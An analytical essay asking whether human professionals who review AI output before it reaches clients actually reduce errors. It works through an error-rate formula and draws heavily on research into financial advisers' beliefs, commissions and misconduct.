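# Does a human intermediary between an AI system and the end user add real oversight?

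## What the intermediary is supposed to do, and how to measure it

Much of what AI systems produce reaches the public through a professional. A financial adviser asks a language model for a draft retirement plan and sends the client an edited version. A claims reviewer at an insurer reads a system's recommendation to refuse a claim, then confirms or overrules it. The professional is an intermediary, someone who receives an AI system's output and decides what the client gets. The client is whoever bears the result, such as an investor, a patient, a litigant or a policyholder. Companies and regulators often treat the intermediary as a safeguard because they expect a trained person to notice when the system is wrong. Some intermediaries do notice, but others only delay the output and put their name on it. It takes measurement to tell which reviewers are useful, and many who look useful would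 turn out not to be.

The chain is much the same in every field. In lending, a system recommends whether to grant a loan, a bank employee decides, and the applicant is given the loan or refused. In medicine, IBM's Watson for Oncology suggested treatments to cancer doctors based on patients' records. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports that the system recommended unsafe or incorrect treatments in a number of cases. Its providers assumed that oncologists would catch them, but many oncologists lacked the time or the understanding of the system to challenge it. In law, a model drafts a court filing, a lawyer signs it, and the litigant bears the result. New York's courts adopted a model rule in 2026 that individual judges may choose to apply. Williams (2026) explains in *From Process to Evidence* that under this rule, by signing,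 the lawyer certifies that they carefully reviewed the AI-assisted text.

### Three jobs under one name

"Review" can mean three different things in these examples.

The intermediary may select which of the system's outputs reach the client. A bank employee who distrusts a recommendation can decline to follow it without knowing where the system went wrong.

The intermediary may correct the AI's errors. This takes more than noticing them, because an oncologist who notices that a chemotherapy suggestion looks odd still has to come up with the right treatment.

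The intermediary may also answer for the output, by taking the blame, the court sanction or the lawsuit. A person can do this without reading the output. In Williams's account, a lawyer who certifies a filing accepts personal responsibility for whatever the tool produced, but does not claim that relying on the tool was right. Accepting responsibility may make the lawyer more careful, and it gives the client someone to hold liable. But it does not correct errors in the text, and what the law requires of the signer is a separate question from how many errors get through.

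### Compared with what?

Suppose a lawyer reviews a hundred AI-drafted filings and changes six. The log of changes would look the same whether the lawyer fixed six errors, leaving those clients better off, or changed six correct filings on a hunch, leaving them worse off. Judging whether the lawyer added real oversight therefore requires comparing what the clients received with what they would have received from the AI alone. The EDPS similarly defines "effective" oversight as human involvement with a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

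A hospital that buys an AI tool will naturally make a different comparison, between doctors who have the tool and doctors who don't. In *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, Lijo (2026) proposes doing this carefully by running both workflows until someone hands over a finished product, then having an auditor count the defects without knowing which workflow produced which product. The result shows whether the AI was worth buying, but not whether the doctor adds anything to the AI.

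The two baselines can give very different results. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, put questions on general knowledge, long documents and the detection of deception to the model GPT-5-mini and to people recruited online. They then combined the two by choosing the human or the AI answer according to how confident each was. On the test questions, the people alone were right 49.9% of the time (by majority vote), the AI alone 68.9%, and the combination 69.3%. The combination therefore gained 19.4 points over the people but only 0.4 over the AI. The participants were not professionals and were not reviewing a draft, so the percentages do not carry over to a clinic or a law office, although the choice of baseline matters just as much there.

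That tiny gain fits a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan's summary, the combinations were more likely to succeed on tasks where people already outperformed the AI and on tasks that involved creating content.

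### The arithmetic of a second look

Three numbers decide whether review lowers the error rate:

- q, the AI's error rate: the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone looks at them.
- d, the catch rate: the share of wrong outputs that the intermediary notices and puts right.
- f, the spoil rate: the share of correct outputs that the intermediary changes into wrong ones.

After the review, the client can receive an error from two directions. Some AI errors escape, and these make up q(1 − d) of all outputs. The intermediary also creates some errors, and these make up (1 − q)f. So:

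**final error rate = q(1 − d) + (1 − q)f**

Lijo uses only the first term, in a model of how long a worker will spend checking, and assumes that every repaired draft is sound. This is reasonable when the reviewer is comparing a figure with a company's accounts, but less so for a diagnosis or an investment recommendation, where the reviewer can replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

If an AI is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 outputs contain 50 wrong ones and 950 right ones. An intermediary with a catch rate of 40% corrects 20 of the 50 and misses 30. If the same person spoils 1% of the good outputs, that adds 9.5 errors on average, so the client receives 39.5 errors per thousand, and the review has lowered the error rate from 5% to 3.95%. If the spoil rate is 3% and the catch rate is still 40%, the intermediary adds 28.5 errors, for a total of 58.5. The final error rate is then 5.85%, which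 is worse than sending everything out unread.

The break-even point follows from the formula. Review helps only if the errors removed, qd, outnumber the errors added, (1 − q)f, which means that d/f must exceed (1 − q)/q. How demanding that is depends on how good the AI already is:

| AI error rate q | d/f must exceed | Highest tolerable spoil rate if d = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 17% |
| 10% | 9 | 4.4% |
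| 5% | 19 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.04% |

At an error rate of 1%, an intermediary who catches 40% of the mistakes must spoil no more than about one in 250 correct outputs to avoid adding more errors than they remove. That is a high standard for anyone actually exercising judgement.

A catch rate reported alone therefore proves very little. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes that without some limit or penalty on false alarms, a checker who rejected everything would detect every error. Real reviewers fall somewhere between rejecting everything and accepting everything, and a more suspicious reviewer will usually have both a higher d and a higher f.

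The data of Xu and colleagues give a rough idea of how large f could be in practice. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions. Since the AI was wrong on about 31%, reviewers drawn from that crowd could at best have corrected fewer than a third of its errors. The same figures imply that the people were wrong and the AI right on roughly 28% of questions, so a reviewer who overruled the AI at every disagreement would have corrected about 9% of the answers and made about 28% wrong.

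People do hold on to their own answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared ways of combining human and AI judgements on ten datasets, in which the AI was right 77% of the time. People who had already made up their minds accepted correct AI advice in only 34% of cases. This figure likely overstates the problem for an intermediary who reads the AI's draft before forming an opinion. That person is more likely to have the opposite weakness and change nothing.

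A fair objection is that the formula treats all errors as equally serious, when a fabricated precedent in a court filing is worse than a clumsy paragraph. If an AI error harms the client ten times as much as an error the reviewer introduces, the ratio that d/f must exceed falls by a factor of ten, from 99 to 9.9 at q = 1%. So a reviewer who reliably stops disasters can be worth having even if they make the average output slightly worse. But someone still has to show that the reviewer stops disasters, and a count of corrections won't show that either.

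### Why a better AI is harder to improve on

The table holds d fixed as the AI gets better, but in reality d probably falls. The clearest evidence comes from face recognition, where a human reviewer looks at two photographs that an algorithm has matched and judges whether they show the same person. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) found that even untrained reviewers removed a significant share of the false matches under a range of settings. At the strictest security setting, where the algorithm wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of different people, the share of false matches that reviewers detected fell by more than half compared with looser settings. The false matches that remain at the stricter setting are harder for people to spot. Detection also differed between algorithms with comparable error rates, so a person's catch rate with one system can't be assumed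 to hold for another.

If q drops from 5% to 1% and d also drops from 40% to 20%, the highest tolerable spoil rate under the formula falls from 2.1% to 0.2%, or one in every 500 correct outputs.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), in discussing how much AI output a supervisor can handle, notes that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately, so verifying very accurate output can take more effort than verifying sloppy output. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon in which the pay needed to keep reviewers vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable.

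Current systems' error rates vary too much to conclude that review is no longer useful. On a test of factual questions by the firm Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer in 4% of the cases where it failed to give the right one (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), compared with 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). These percentages are not q, because they exclude every question the model answered correctly (*AA-Omniscience v1.1*). Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and had a rate of 11% on the rest, so it gave wrong answers to about 4.6% of all questions, close to the 5% in the worked example.

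### Errors that slip past

Three features of the work pull the catch rate down.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs. If the intermediary accepts every output, d and f are both zero and the final error rate is q. The client is then no worse off than with the AI alone, except that they wrongly believe somebody checked the output.

A shared error is a mistake that the AI and the intermediary both tend to make, so review cannot remove it. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model the overlap between what the person knows and what the AI knows. A doctor who reads a test result and then sees an AI recommendation based on the same result may mistake the agreement for a second piece of evidence. In their model, if the AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not, the AI alone eventually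 performs best. How soon depends on the overlap, and in some fields that point may still be a long way off. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Medical professionals and AI systems made systematically different errors, which cancelled out when the researchers pooled the answers. Pooling independent diagnoses differs from reviewing a draft that already contains one, but the result does show that there are errors for a reviewer to catch.

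The third feature is whether the error is in the output or missing from it. An error of commission is a wrong statement in the output, such as an invented citation, which the reviewer can look up. An error of omission is the absence of something the output needed. Williams points out that nothing in a legal draft shows which controlling authority it has missed, so a reviewer can find the gap only by redoing the research the tool was meant to save. A lawyer can catch most fake cases but few missing ones, and any single figure for d averages the two rates.

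### Financial advice as evidence

Experiments on professionals who review AI output are recent. Financial advice provides a much longer record of people acting as intermediaries between a supplier and a client, and it is unusually well suited to measurement.

An account statement shows what the client earned after fees, and a researcher can compare that with the return on a cheap index fund. Luck affects any one year's result, but some advice is bad whatever the market does. A dominated product leaves the buyer worse off than an available alternative in every circumstance, like the more expensive of two otherwise identical funds that track the same index. A commission schedule shows what the adviser earns from each sale, so researchers can put a figure on a conflict of interest, in which the adviser gains from advice that is worse for the client. Regulation is also long established (the US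 Investment Advisers Act dates from 1940), and rules changed at different times in different countries, so researchers can compare behaviour before and after.

The analogy is limited because advisers in this literature choose among firms' products rather than check machine-written drafts. An adviser who dislikes a fund can recommend another but cannot rewrite it, so these studies provide a lot of evidence about selecting products but almost none about correcting them. The incentives also differ, since a fund company may pay an adviser to pass on its product, whereas a lawyer who passes on an AI draft mostly saves time. Findings about how pay and disclosure distort an intermediary's judgement should still apply reasonably well to AI, but measuring how often intermediaries catch invented citations requires studies of people reviewing drafts.

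## How financial advisers filter what reaches the client

A financial adviser who looks over a new client's existing portfolio is doing something much like reviewing a draft. The adviser can correct a mistake in it, leave the mistake alone, or replace something sound with something worse. To find out which happens, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012), in *The Market for Financial Advice*, planted mistakes in portfolios and sent trained auditors to advisers' offices, posing as ordinary people who wanted help with their savings.

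### Planted mistakes

*Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs* (Schoar, 2025) reports results from 456 visits in Boston and New York. Each auditor presented one of four portfolios. One had 30% of the money in sectors that had recently done well, and the auditor asked about putting more into them, which is called return chasing. Another had 30% in shares of the auditor's supposed employer, which is dangerous because the client could lose job and savings together. A third was diversified and needed no repair. It consisted of index funds, which are cheap funds that copy a market index instead of trying to beat it. The control portfolio held cash and certificates of deposit. The return-chasing and company-stock portfolios test whether advisers catch mistakes, and the index-fund portfolio tests whether they make a sound portfolio worse.

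Advisers recommended actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments to try to beat the market and charge higher fees, in 50% of visits. They recommended index funds in 10%. Schoar also compares reactions to the different portfolios in a sample of about 200 visits. Advisers were 17 percentage points less likely to encourage a client who held company stock than one who chased returns, so they did push back somewhat against a real mistake. But they resisted the index-fund portfolio most, although it had nothing wrong with it. They were 28 points less likely to encourage that client than the return chaser, and 40 points more likely to discourage the client outright.

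After 70% of visits, the auditors said they would go back to the same adviser with their own money. Client satisfaction is evidently a poor guide to whether an intermediary is catching errors.

Some people in the profession objected that the 2012 study had mainly tested salespeople. Most of the advisers worked for banks and retail brokerages, and few had a fiduciary duty, meaning a legal duty to put the client's interests first. They argued that the audit showed only that people with little training in advice or responsibility for it give bad advice. Schoar's report that the effects were stronger for brokers than for fiduciary advisers partly supports this objection. The results don't show that every qualified planner gives bad advice, but they do describe what a member of the public could expect from someone with "financial adviser" on their business card. A client who is told that "a professional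 reviews every plan" knows similarly little about who that professional is.

The audit also can't show why advisers steer people out of index funds. Some may do it for the commission and others because they believe index funds are a bad investment, but both would have behaved the same way in front of an auditor.

### Advisers who bought what they recommended

One way to separate the two explanations is to look at how advisers invest their own money. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) uses trading records from two Canadian firms, which an earlier version of the paper (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2018) describes in detail. The records run from 1999 to 2013 and cover 488,263 clients and 4,407 advisers, 3,276 of whom kept a personal portfolio at their own firm. The advisers earned commissions and had no fiduciary duty, but they could recommend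 any mutual fund on the market. Clients could not see an adviser's personal portfolio unless the adviser showed it to them.

The advisers invested much as their clients did, and on several measures slightly worse:

| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of assets in passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Average rank of purchased funds by previous year's return | 60th percentile | 63rd percentile |
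| Yearly turnover in ordinary (non-retirement) accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Average yearly expense ratio of funds bought | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Return against benchmark, after all fees and rebates | about −3.2% a year | about −3.0% a year |

The last row compares each group with a passive portfolio that had the same exposure to the main market risks. Before fees, neither group's result differed reliably from that benchmark. After fees, both trailed it by roughly 3% a year, even though the advisers' figure includes the commissions they earned on their own purchases. After twenty years of such a shortfall, a saver would have a little over half of what the benchmark would have produced. Index funds were rare in Canada at the time, but more than half of the hundred largest fund families offered a passive option.

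To test whether advisers held these funds just so they could truthfully tell clients "I own this myself," Linnainmaa and colleagues followed advisers who had left the industry and no longer had clients to impress. In a still earlier version of the paper, which drew on three firms, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2016) compared each adviser before and after leaving. Of six trading habits, only return chasing declined significantly at the 5% level. The former advisers' average fund fee fell by 0.13 percentage points, but only because they changed the types of asset they held. Within each type, they kept choosing funds at about the same point in the fee range as before.

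The 2016 version also tests whether advisers used their own portfolios as sales props. The best prop would have been an exact copy of what they sold, and holding such a copy would have earned the average adviser about 1.1 percentage points more per year. Where advisers departed from their clients' portfolios, they followed their own beliefs and earned lower returns as a result.

None of this rules out conflicts of interest. Linnainmaa and colleagues say that pay may be decisive for other advisers, and that a firm could respond to bad incentives by hiring people who sincerely believe in expensive products. The advisers in their sample were closer to franchisees, and the firms screened them only by checking their licences. But people may still sort themselves into the job, since someone who thinks that nobody can reliably beat the market is less likely to choose a career recommending funds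 that try to.

### A sincere reviewer with the same wrong belief

This result is the most worrying one for oversight in the literature on financial advice, because it shows that working professionals can share the errors they are meant to catch. A reviewer who thinks expensive active funds are a good investment will honestly check a draft full of them and find nothing to correct.

The same belief also does damage when the draft is right. Suppose an AI system writes 100 plans, of which 30 recommend costly active funds to people who would do better in index funds, and 70 correctly recommend index funds. An adviser who shares the Canadian sample's beliefs approves all 30 bad plans, so the catch rate is zero. If the adviser also replaces the index funds in half of the good plans, the spoil rate is 50%, and 65 clients end up in the wrong funds instead of 30. The figures are invented, but the direction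 of the effect seems realistic, since advisers in the audit discouraged the index-fund portfolio more than any other.

Most of the obvious remedies assume that the reviewer knows better and needs a reason to act on it. A personal stake in the outcome would not have helped in Canada, where the advisers already had their own savings in the same kinds of fund. More time per file would not help either, and an adviser with misguided beliefs could honestly sign a certificate of careful review like the one in New York's model court rule. Changing what reviewers believe or choosing different reviewers might work, and Linnainmaa and colleagues suggest education and screening. It would also make sense to test reviewers' beliefs before relying on their reviews, using cases where the common professional opinion is known to be wrong.

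A client's returns depend a good deal on which adviser they get. When Linnainmaa and colleagues ranked advisers by how their personal portfolios performed before fees, clients of the bottom tenth earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients of the top tenth.

### Whose portfolio is it?

A reviewer who misses errors in general theory might still be good at noticing that a plan doesn't suit a particular person. This is often the main argument for keeping a human in the chain, because the adviser has met the client. In Schoar's audit, advisers did ask the relevant questions, covering the client's age in 85% of visits and income in 79%.

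A client's circumstances seem to have a limited effect on what the client ends up holding. In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) used records from Canadian households to compare how well two factors explained the differences between people's portfolios. The first was the client's circumstances, including age, risk tolerance and investment horizon. The second was the adviser's identity, measured by what the portfolios of one adviser's clients had in common after accounting for those circumstances. The adviser's identity explained considerably more of the differences.

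*Demand-side and Supply-side Constraints in the Market for Financial Advice* (Reuter and Schoar, 2024), a review of the field, reports large differences between advisers in data covering more than 10,000 advisers and 800,000 clients. In a ranking of advisers by how much risk their clients take, moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile to one at the 75th raises the share of a client's money in risky assets by 20 percentage points. The same move in a ranking by home bias, the tendency to hold too many domestic shares, raises that measure by 32 points. Both comparisons are between clients with the same age, income and stated tolerance for risk.

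Clients may choose advisers who think as they do, so the researchers looked at clients who had to change advisers because the old one died, retired or left. In the 2018 version of the misguided-beliefs study, 85% of such clients stayed with the same firm, and most of those moved together to the same new adviser, which left little room for personal choice. The adviser's identity still mattered. Fixed differences between clients explained 31% of the variation in the relative cost of the funds that displaced clients bought, and adding the adviser raised this to 48%.

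The phrase "one size fits all" in the full title of Foerster and colleagues' paper is a little strong. In the larger sample of the 2018 study, client characteristics and advisers together explained only 26% of the variation in relative fund costs, and some of the rest could be tailoring to facts not recorded on any form, such as a sick parent or a plan to emigrate. But an adviser who gives similar portfolios to dissimilar people is poorly placed to notice when an AI draft also omits adjustments for the client.

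### Where advisers do help

Some people may still be better off with an adviser. The shortfall of 3% a year is measured against a passive portfolio, which many clients would not have held on their own. Reuter and Schoar argue that the right comparison is with what the client would have done alone, which for someone who knows little about finance may be leaving everything in cash.

Jonathan Reuter and John Chalmers studied an Oregon university retirement plan. They identified employees who were likely to want a broker's help, and compared those who used a broker with those who did not. The portfolios of those with a broker had market betas about 0.5 higher. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the stock market. Cash has a beta of 0 and the market as a whole has a beta of 1, so this is a big difference in exposure to the stock market. Many people without a broker had stayed in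 the plan's default, a money market fund that held no shares.

The plan later limited new employees to two providers. One still had a money market fund as its default, but the other's default was a target-date fund, which holds a mix of shares and bonds and shifts towards bonds as retirement approaches. Employees who would once have gone to a broker now tended to use this fund. Compared with the brokers' clients, a person in a target-date fund suited to their age took similar market risk and earned significantly more after fees and adjustment for risk. The brokers had been useful because the alternative was bad, and the target-date fund removed most of that advantage. Similarly, if an AI draft already puts the client in a sensible mix of shares and bonds, persuading the client out of cash doesn't count as a benefit of an adviser's review.

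The evidence for other benefits is mixed. Reuter and Schoar cite Dutch evidence that people with advisers hold better-diversified portfolios, and US evidence that brokers help clients avoid large taxable payouts. The effect on saving is harder to establish. In one survey of US retirement-plan members, Angela Hung and Joanne Yoong found little sign that people who sought advice did better, although advice did improve choices on a hypothetical investment task in their experiment.

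Advisers often say that their real value is in keeping clients calm when markets fall. This fits a respectable theory that a trusted adviser, somewhat like a family doctor, gives nervous people the confidence to bear risk. Reuter and Schoar include steadiness in volatile markets among an adviser's tasks, but some of the evidence they cite suggests otherwise. Investors in US funds sold through brokers lost more from badly timed buying and selling than investors who bought funds directly.

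When advisers raise returns by getting people into the market, fees can cancel the gain. An earlier version of the Canadian study of advisers' influence (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2014) estimated that the average client paid more than 2.7% a year, which used up all of the extra return from taking more risk.

### What the client will accept

An adviser who spots a client's mistake still has to persuade the client to correct it. In an audit of life-insurance agents in India that Reuter and Schoar describe, agents went along with customers' mistaken beliefs even when correcting those beliefs would have earned a larger commission. Presumably they thought customers would leave if they heard an unwelcome opinion.

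Schoar and Sun (2025), in *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, ran an experiment with Boston-area participants in 2012 to test how people respond to such opinions. Participants first said whether they thought it was better to pick promising industries and time the market or to hold a cheap, diversified portfolio. Each then watched a randomly assigned video in which an actor playing an adviser argued for one of these approaches. Afterwards, participants rated the advice and chose among six funds, knowing they might win $3,000 invested in the fund they picked.

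People rated advice that contradicted their beliefs about 0.6 points lower on a nine-point scale, but many followed it anyway. Among those who initially favoured active investing, the video on index funds raised the share who chose an index fund by about 58 percentage points compared with the video on active investing. Among those who initially favoured passive investing, the active video raised the share who chose an active fund by 47 points. So prior beliefs lower clients' opinion of good advice more than they stop clients from following it, at least in a laboratory, a few minutes after a professional-sounding video and with no chance to look for a more agreeable adviser.

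Less encouragingly, only participants with high financial literacy told good advice from bad. They moved towards index funds after the passive video and did not change their beliefs after the active one, while those with low literacy moved about equally far towards whichever strategy the video recommended. The clients who most need an intermediary to catch mistakes are therefore also the least able to notice when the intermediary makes them.

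Getting people to listen to advice at all may be the bigger obstacle. *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?*, a 2012 field study by Utpal Bhattacharya and co-authors, found that few investors took up advice free of sales bias when it was available to them. Schoar and Sun cite the study as evidence that people with low financial literacy are especially unlikely to do so. Low uptake matters a lot when clients have to ask for human review, but less when a firm routinely sends every AI-drafted plan through an adviser.

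### Do advisers and language models make different mistakes?

A study by Ylva Baeckström and Roman Matkovskyy provides the best direct evidence on whether advisers and language models make different mistakes. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) summarises the published results. The researchers presented ten fictional wealthy clients to 190 professional advisers and nine language models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. For each client, the adviser or model chose one of seven portfolios, from very cautious to very risky.

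The human advisers' recommendations partly reflected their own preferences. In *Financial advice behavior*, a working-paper version with only two models, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) found that advisers with more shares in their own portfolios also had more shares in their real clients' portfolios. The link weakened with age and experience. With the fictional clients, advisers who took more risk personally were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios. This matches the Canadian pattern, but in another country, a much wealthier market and an experiment where every adviser saw the same clients.

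The language models did not project in this way once the researchers removed personal details about the adviser from the prompt. But most of them had another weakness, bunching clients together in cautious portfolios and responding less to differences in the clients' circumstances. In the working paper, advisers chose an average of 3.68 on the scale from 1 to 7. Gemini, without the personal details, averaged 1.15 steps lower, and ChatGPT only 0.19.

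For most of the models tested, the professionals and the AI tended to favour different levels of risk. An adviser who read a cautious draft recommendation for a young client with a secure income might well raise the risk level by a step or two, and be right to. But some newer models recommended more risk than the advisers did, and one configuration of GPT-5.2 closely matched the overall spread of the advisers' recommendations. An adviser who likes risk would be the wrong person to check a model that also favours it. Matching the overall spread is harder to interpret, because two reviewers can recommend the same number of risky portfolios but give them to different clients. A firm would need to compare its advisers' recommendations with its model's for each client, and do so again whenever it changes the model.

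The difference is limited evidence, for three reasons. The study has no correct answers to check against, so when an adviser and a model disagree about a client, nobody knows which is wrong. The seven portfolios differed in their mix of assets, and choosing among them does not show whether an adviser would catch an overpriced fund, which the Canadian advisers failed to do. And in late 2019 and early 2020, the advisers made their choices without seeing an AI draft. Baeckström and Matkovskyy propose that an AI write the first version and a qualified adviser be able to override it, but they did not test that arrangement, and an adviser who sees a cautious recommendation first may settle near it.

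The estimates show how much a good correction could be worth and how easily the adviser's fee could cancel the gain. Over 20 years, £100,000 grew to about £230,700 under the average human recommendation and to £189,100 under the most cautious AI configuration. After a typical adviser's fee of 1% a year, the human figure fell to £190,300, so the client would keep about £1,200 of a gap of more than £40,000.

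## How pay changes what the intermediary passes on

The Canadian advisers who filled their own portfolios with expensive funds were mistaken but sincere. Other advisers know which product suits the client but recommend the worse one because it pays them more.

Both problems appear in the Canadian data. In *Costly Financial Advice*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2015) looked at funds that charge investors a penalty for selling early. The fund company typically pays the adviser 5% of the purchase up front, and the client's penalty shrinks each year until it disappears after the seventh. From then on, the adviser can move the client into another fund and collect a new commission. This incentive had a clear effect. Advisers moved clients, almost always into a fund of the same style, so the trade did nothing for the client. Yet pay explained little about advisers' general approach to investing.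 Differences in pay explained only 0.4% of the variation in how much their clients chased returns, and adding the advisers' own return chasing raised this to 11.2%.

### The adviser's calculation

In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2011), the economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani model how an adviser weighs commissions against a client's interests. The client must choose between products A and B but can't judge which is the better match. The adviser can judge, though not perfectly, and puts the probability that A is the better match at p. The sellers pay the adviser commissions of c_A and c_B. If the adviser sells the wrong product, they incur a penalty w, which may be a fine, lost future business or a bad conscience.

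If the adviser recommends A, the chance of a mismatch is 1 − p, and if the adviser recommends B, it is p. The adviser therefore recommends A when

**c_A − c_B > w(1 − 2p)**

The left side is the extra commission on A, and the right side is the extra expected cost of recommending it. Rearranging the inequality shows that the adviser paid by commission recommends A whenever p is above 1/2 − (c_A − c_B)/(2w). An unbiased adviser would recommend A whenever p is above 1/2.

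Suppose A pays $500, B pays $200 and an unsuitable sale costs the adviser $1,000. A client comes in for whom A has only a 40% chance of being the better match. Recommending A adds $300 in commission and $200 in expected cost, so the adviser recommends A. For a client with a 30% chance, the extra cost rises to $400 and the adviser recommends B. The cutoff is 35%, and it moves with w:

| Cost to the adviser of an unsuitable sale (w) | Adviser recommends A when p is above | Share of clients steered to the worse match |
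|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 45% | 5% |
| $1,000 | 35% | 15% |
| $600 | 25% | 25% |
| $300 | 0% | 50% |

The last column assumes that clients are spread evenly over all values of p. In the bottom row, the adviser recommends A to everybody.

Bias of this kind affects close calls first. An adviser who recommends a product with a 45% chance of being the better match can give a plausible reason for it, and an auditor who saw only that file would probably accept it. The bias becomes visible only across many files. In the model, high pay is also harmless in itself. If A and B both paid $5,000, the left side would be zero and the advice would be unbiased.

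### An employee who might get caught

The adviser in this model is independent. In *Misselling through Agents*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2009) turn to a seller's own employee, who has to find customers and also tell them honestly whether the product suits them. The employee gets a salary S, plus a commission b for a sale, but loses both if the firm learns that the sale was unsuitable. If r is the chance that the product is wrong for this customer, and m is the chance that the firm finds out about a wrong sale, the employee recommends buying when

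**(S + b)(1 − mr) > S**

With a salary of $1,000, a commission of $100 and a 25% chance of detection, the employee will recommend the product to anyone whose chance of being harmed is below about 36%. Doubling the chance of detection to 50% halves that limit to about 18%.

The firm could also lower the commission, but then the employee would have less reason to look for customers. The firm can't easily reward finding customers and advising them separately, because an employee who made no sales in a week may have done nothing or may have met several customers and rightly told them not to buy. Inderst and Ottaviani find that a firm will accept more bad sales when customers are hard to find or when bad sales are hard to detect, even if it pays a penalty for each one. Having one person find customers and another advise them reduces the problem.

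### Two bonds with the same risk

The clearest evidence that real advisers respond to commissions comes from reverse convertibles. These are bonds that pay fixed interest but may repay the investor in a company's shares rather than cash if the share price falls below a set level. Egan (2019), in *Brokers versus Retail Investors*, collected data on all one-year reverse convertibles issued in the United States from 2008 to 2012. Banks often issued two at once that were identical except for the interest rate and the broker's fee. The one with the lower rate was worse for investors, but brokers typically earned twice as much for selling it.

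*Brokers vs. Retail Investors* (Egan, 2014), an earlier version of the paper, describes two bonds that JPMorgan Chase issued on 30 June 2008, both linked to Microsoft's share price. The better bond paid 11.25% interest and earned the broker a 2.15% fee, while the worse one paid 9.00% and earned the broker 3.09%. Investors bought more than ten times as much of the worse bond. On a $10,000 purchase of the worse bond, the broker gained an extra $94 and the client lost $225 in interest.

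Across all such pairs in the 2014 version, investors bought 16% more of the dominated bonds, on which the broker's fee was 1.12 percentage points higher on average. Choosing the better bond would have raised their risk-adjusted return by 1.6% on average.

Misguided beliefs can't explain this as they explain the Canadian portfolios, because no theory of the stock market makes 9.00% better than 11.25% on the same terms. Ignorance might explain some of it, since a broker may not have known about the better bond or may not have had it to sell. But bonds with higher fees generally sold more, other things being equal, and the bank paid those fees, so they gave clients no reason to prefer those bonds. In Inderst and Ottaviani's terms, a dominated bond has no chance of being the better match. A broker who could offer both would recommend the worse Microsoft bond only if the broker expected the resulting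 fines, lost business and guilt to amount to less than $94 per $10,000.

Egan also estimated a model of how clients and brokers find each other and used it to simulate other arrangements. Alpha Architect (2020), an asset manager that summarised the published article, reports that clients who picked bonds at random without a broker would have earned 0.05 to 0.21 percentage points more, so brokers in this market did slightly worse than chance. If brokers had to show each client the best bond available, returns would have risen by 0.95 to 1.20 points. Both estimates assume that banks would have kept issuing the same bonds, which is doubtful because a bank has little reason to create a dominated bond that nobody will sell. But the gap between them suggests that a broker with the right incentives is worth much more to the client than no broker.

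Nor were the victims especially poor. The typical buyer had an income above $100,000 and a net worth of at least $250,000.

### Bonuses that link one client to the next

Many advisers get a bonus for reaching a sales target as well as a commission on each sale. In *When Liability is Not Enough*, Honda, Inderst and Ottaviani (2022) show how a target makes the advice to one client depend on what an earlier client bought. Suppose products A and B pay equal commissions, an unsuitable sale costs the adviser $1,000, and each seller pays a $200 bonus if both of the adviser's two clients buy its product. After selling A to the first client, the adviser will recommend A to the second if it has at least a 40% chance of being the better match. If the first client bought B, the adviser will recommend A only if that chance is above 60%. If the two products are equally suitable for the second client, the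 adviser will recommend whichever one the first client bought.

The model's more surprising result is that advice stays just as biased when a regulator raises the penalties advisers pay for unsuitable sales, because sellers change the pay scheme in response. They spend less on inducements overall but put more of the money into the bonus. Ethics training fails too, because sellers offset it by offering a steeper bonus to advisers who care more about clients. Honda and colleagues conclude that regulators should control the bonuses directly.

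An exact cancellation is unlikely outside a model with two identical sellers, each free to rewrite its contracts, and some evidence suggests that targets matter in practice. Honda and colleagues cite a study of mortgage officers by Konstantinos Tzioumis and Matthew Gee, which found that sales rose sharply at the end of the month while the time spent processing applications fell notably. A rush of applicants might explain the higher sales, but applications probably don't need less scrutiny at the end of the month. The US Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, explicitly allows lenders to pay mortgage originators according to the number of loans they make in a given period.

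### What happens to advisers who are caught

How much an unsuitable sale hurts an adviser depends partly on what happens to their career. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) studied this in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, using the public disciplinary records of US financial advisers. Seven per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. Roughly a third of those with a record were repeat offenders.

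An earlier version (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) explains the method. The data cover about 1.2 million advisers from 2005 to 2015. Of 23 categories of disclosure, the researchers counted only six as misconduct, including regulatory offences, criminal offences and disputes that ended in the customer's favour. The median settlement was $40,000. The 7% leaves out a lot of bad advice. It would often exclude the sale of a dominated bond, because a broker without a fiduciary duty could do it legally, and it would exclude anything the client never noticed.

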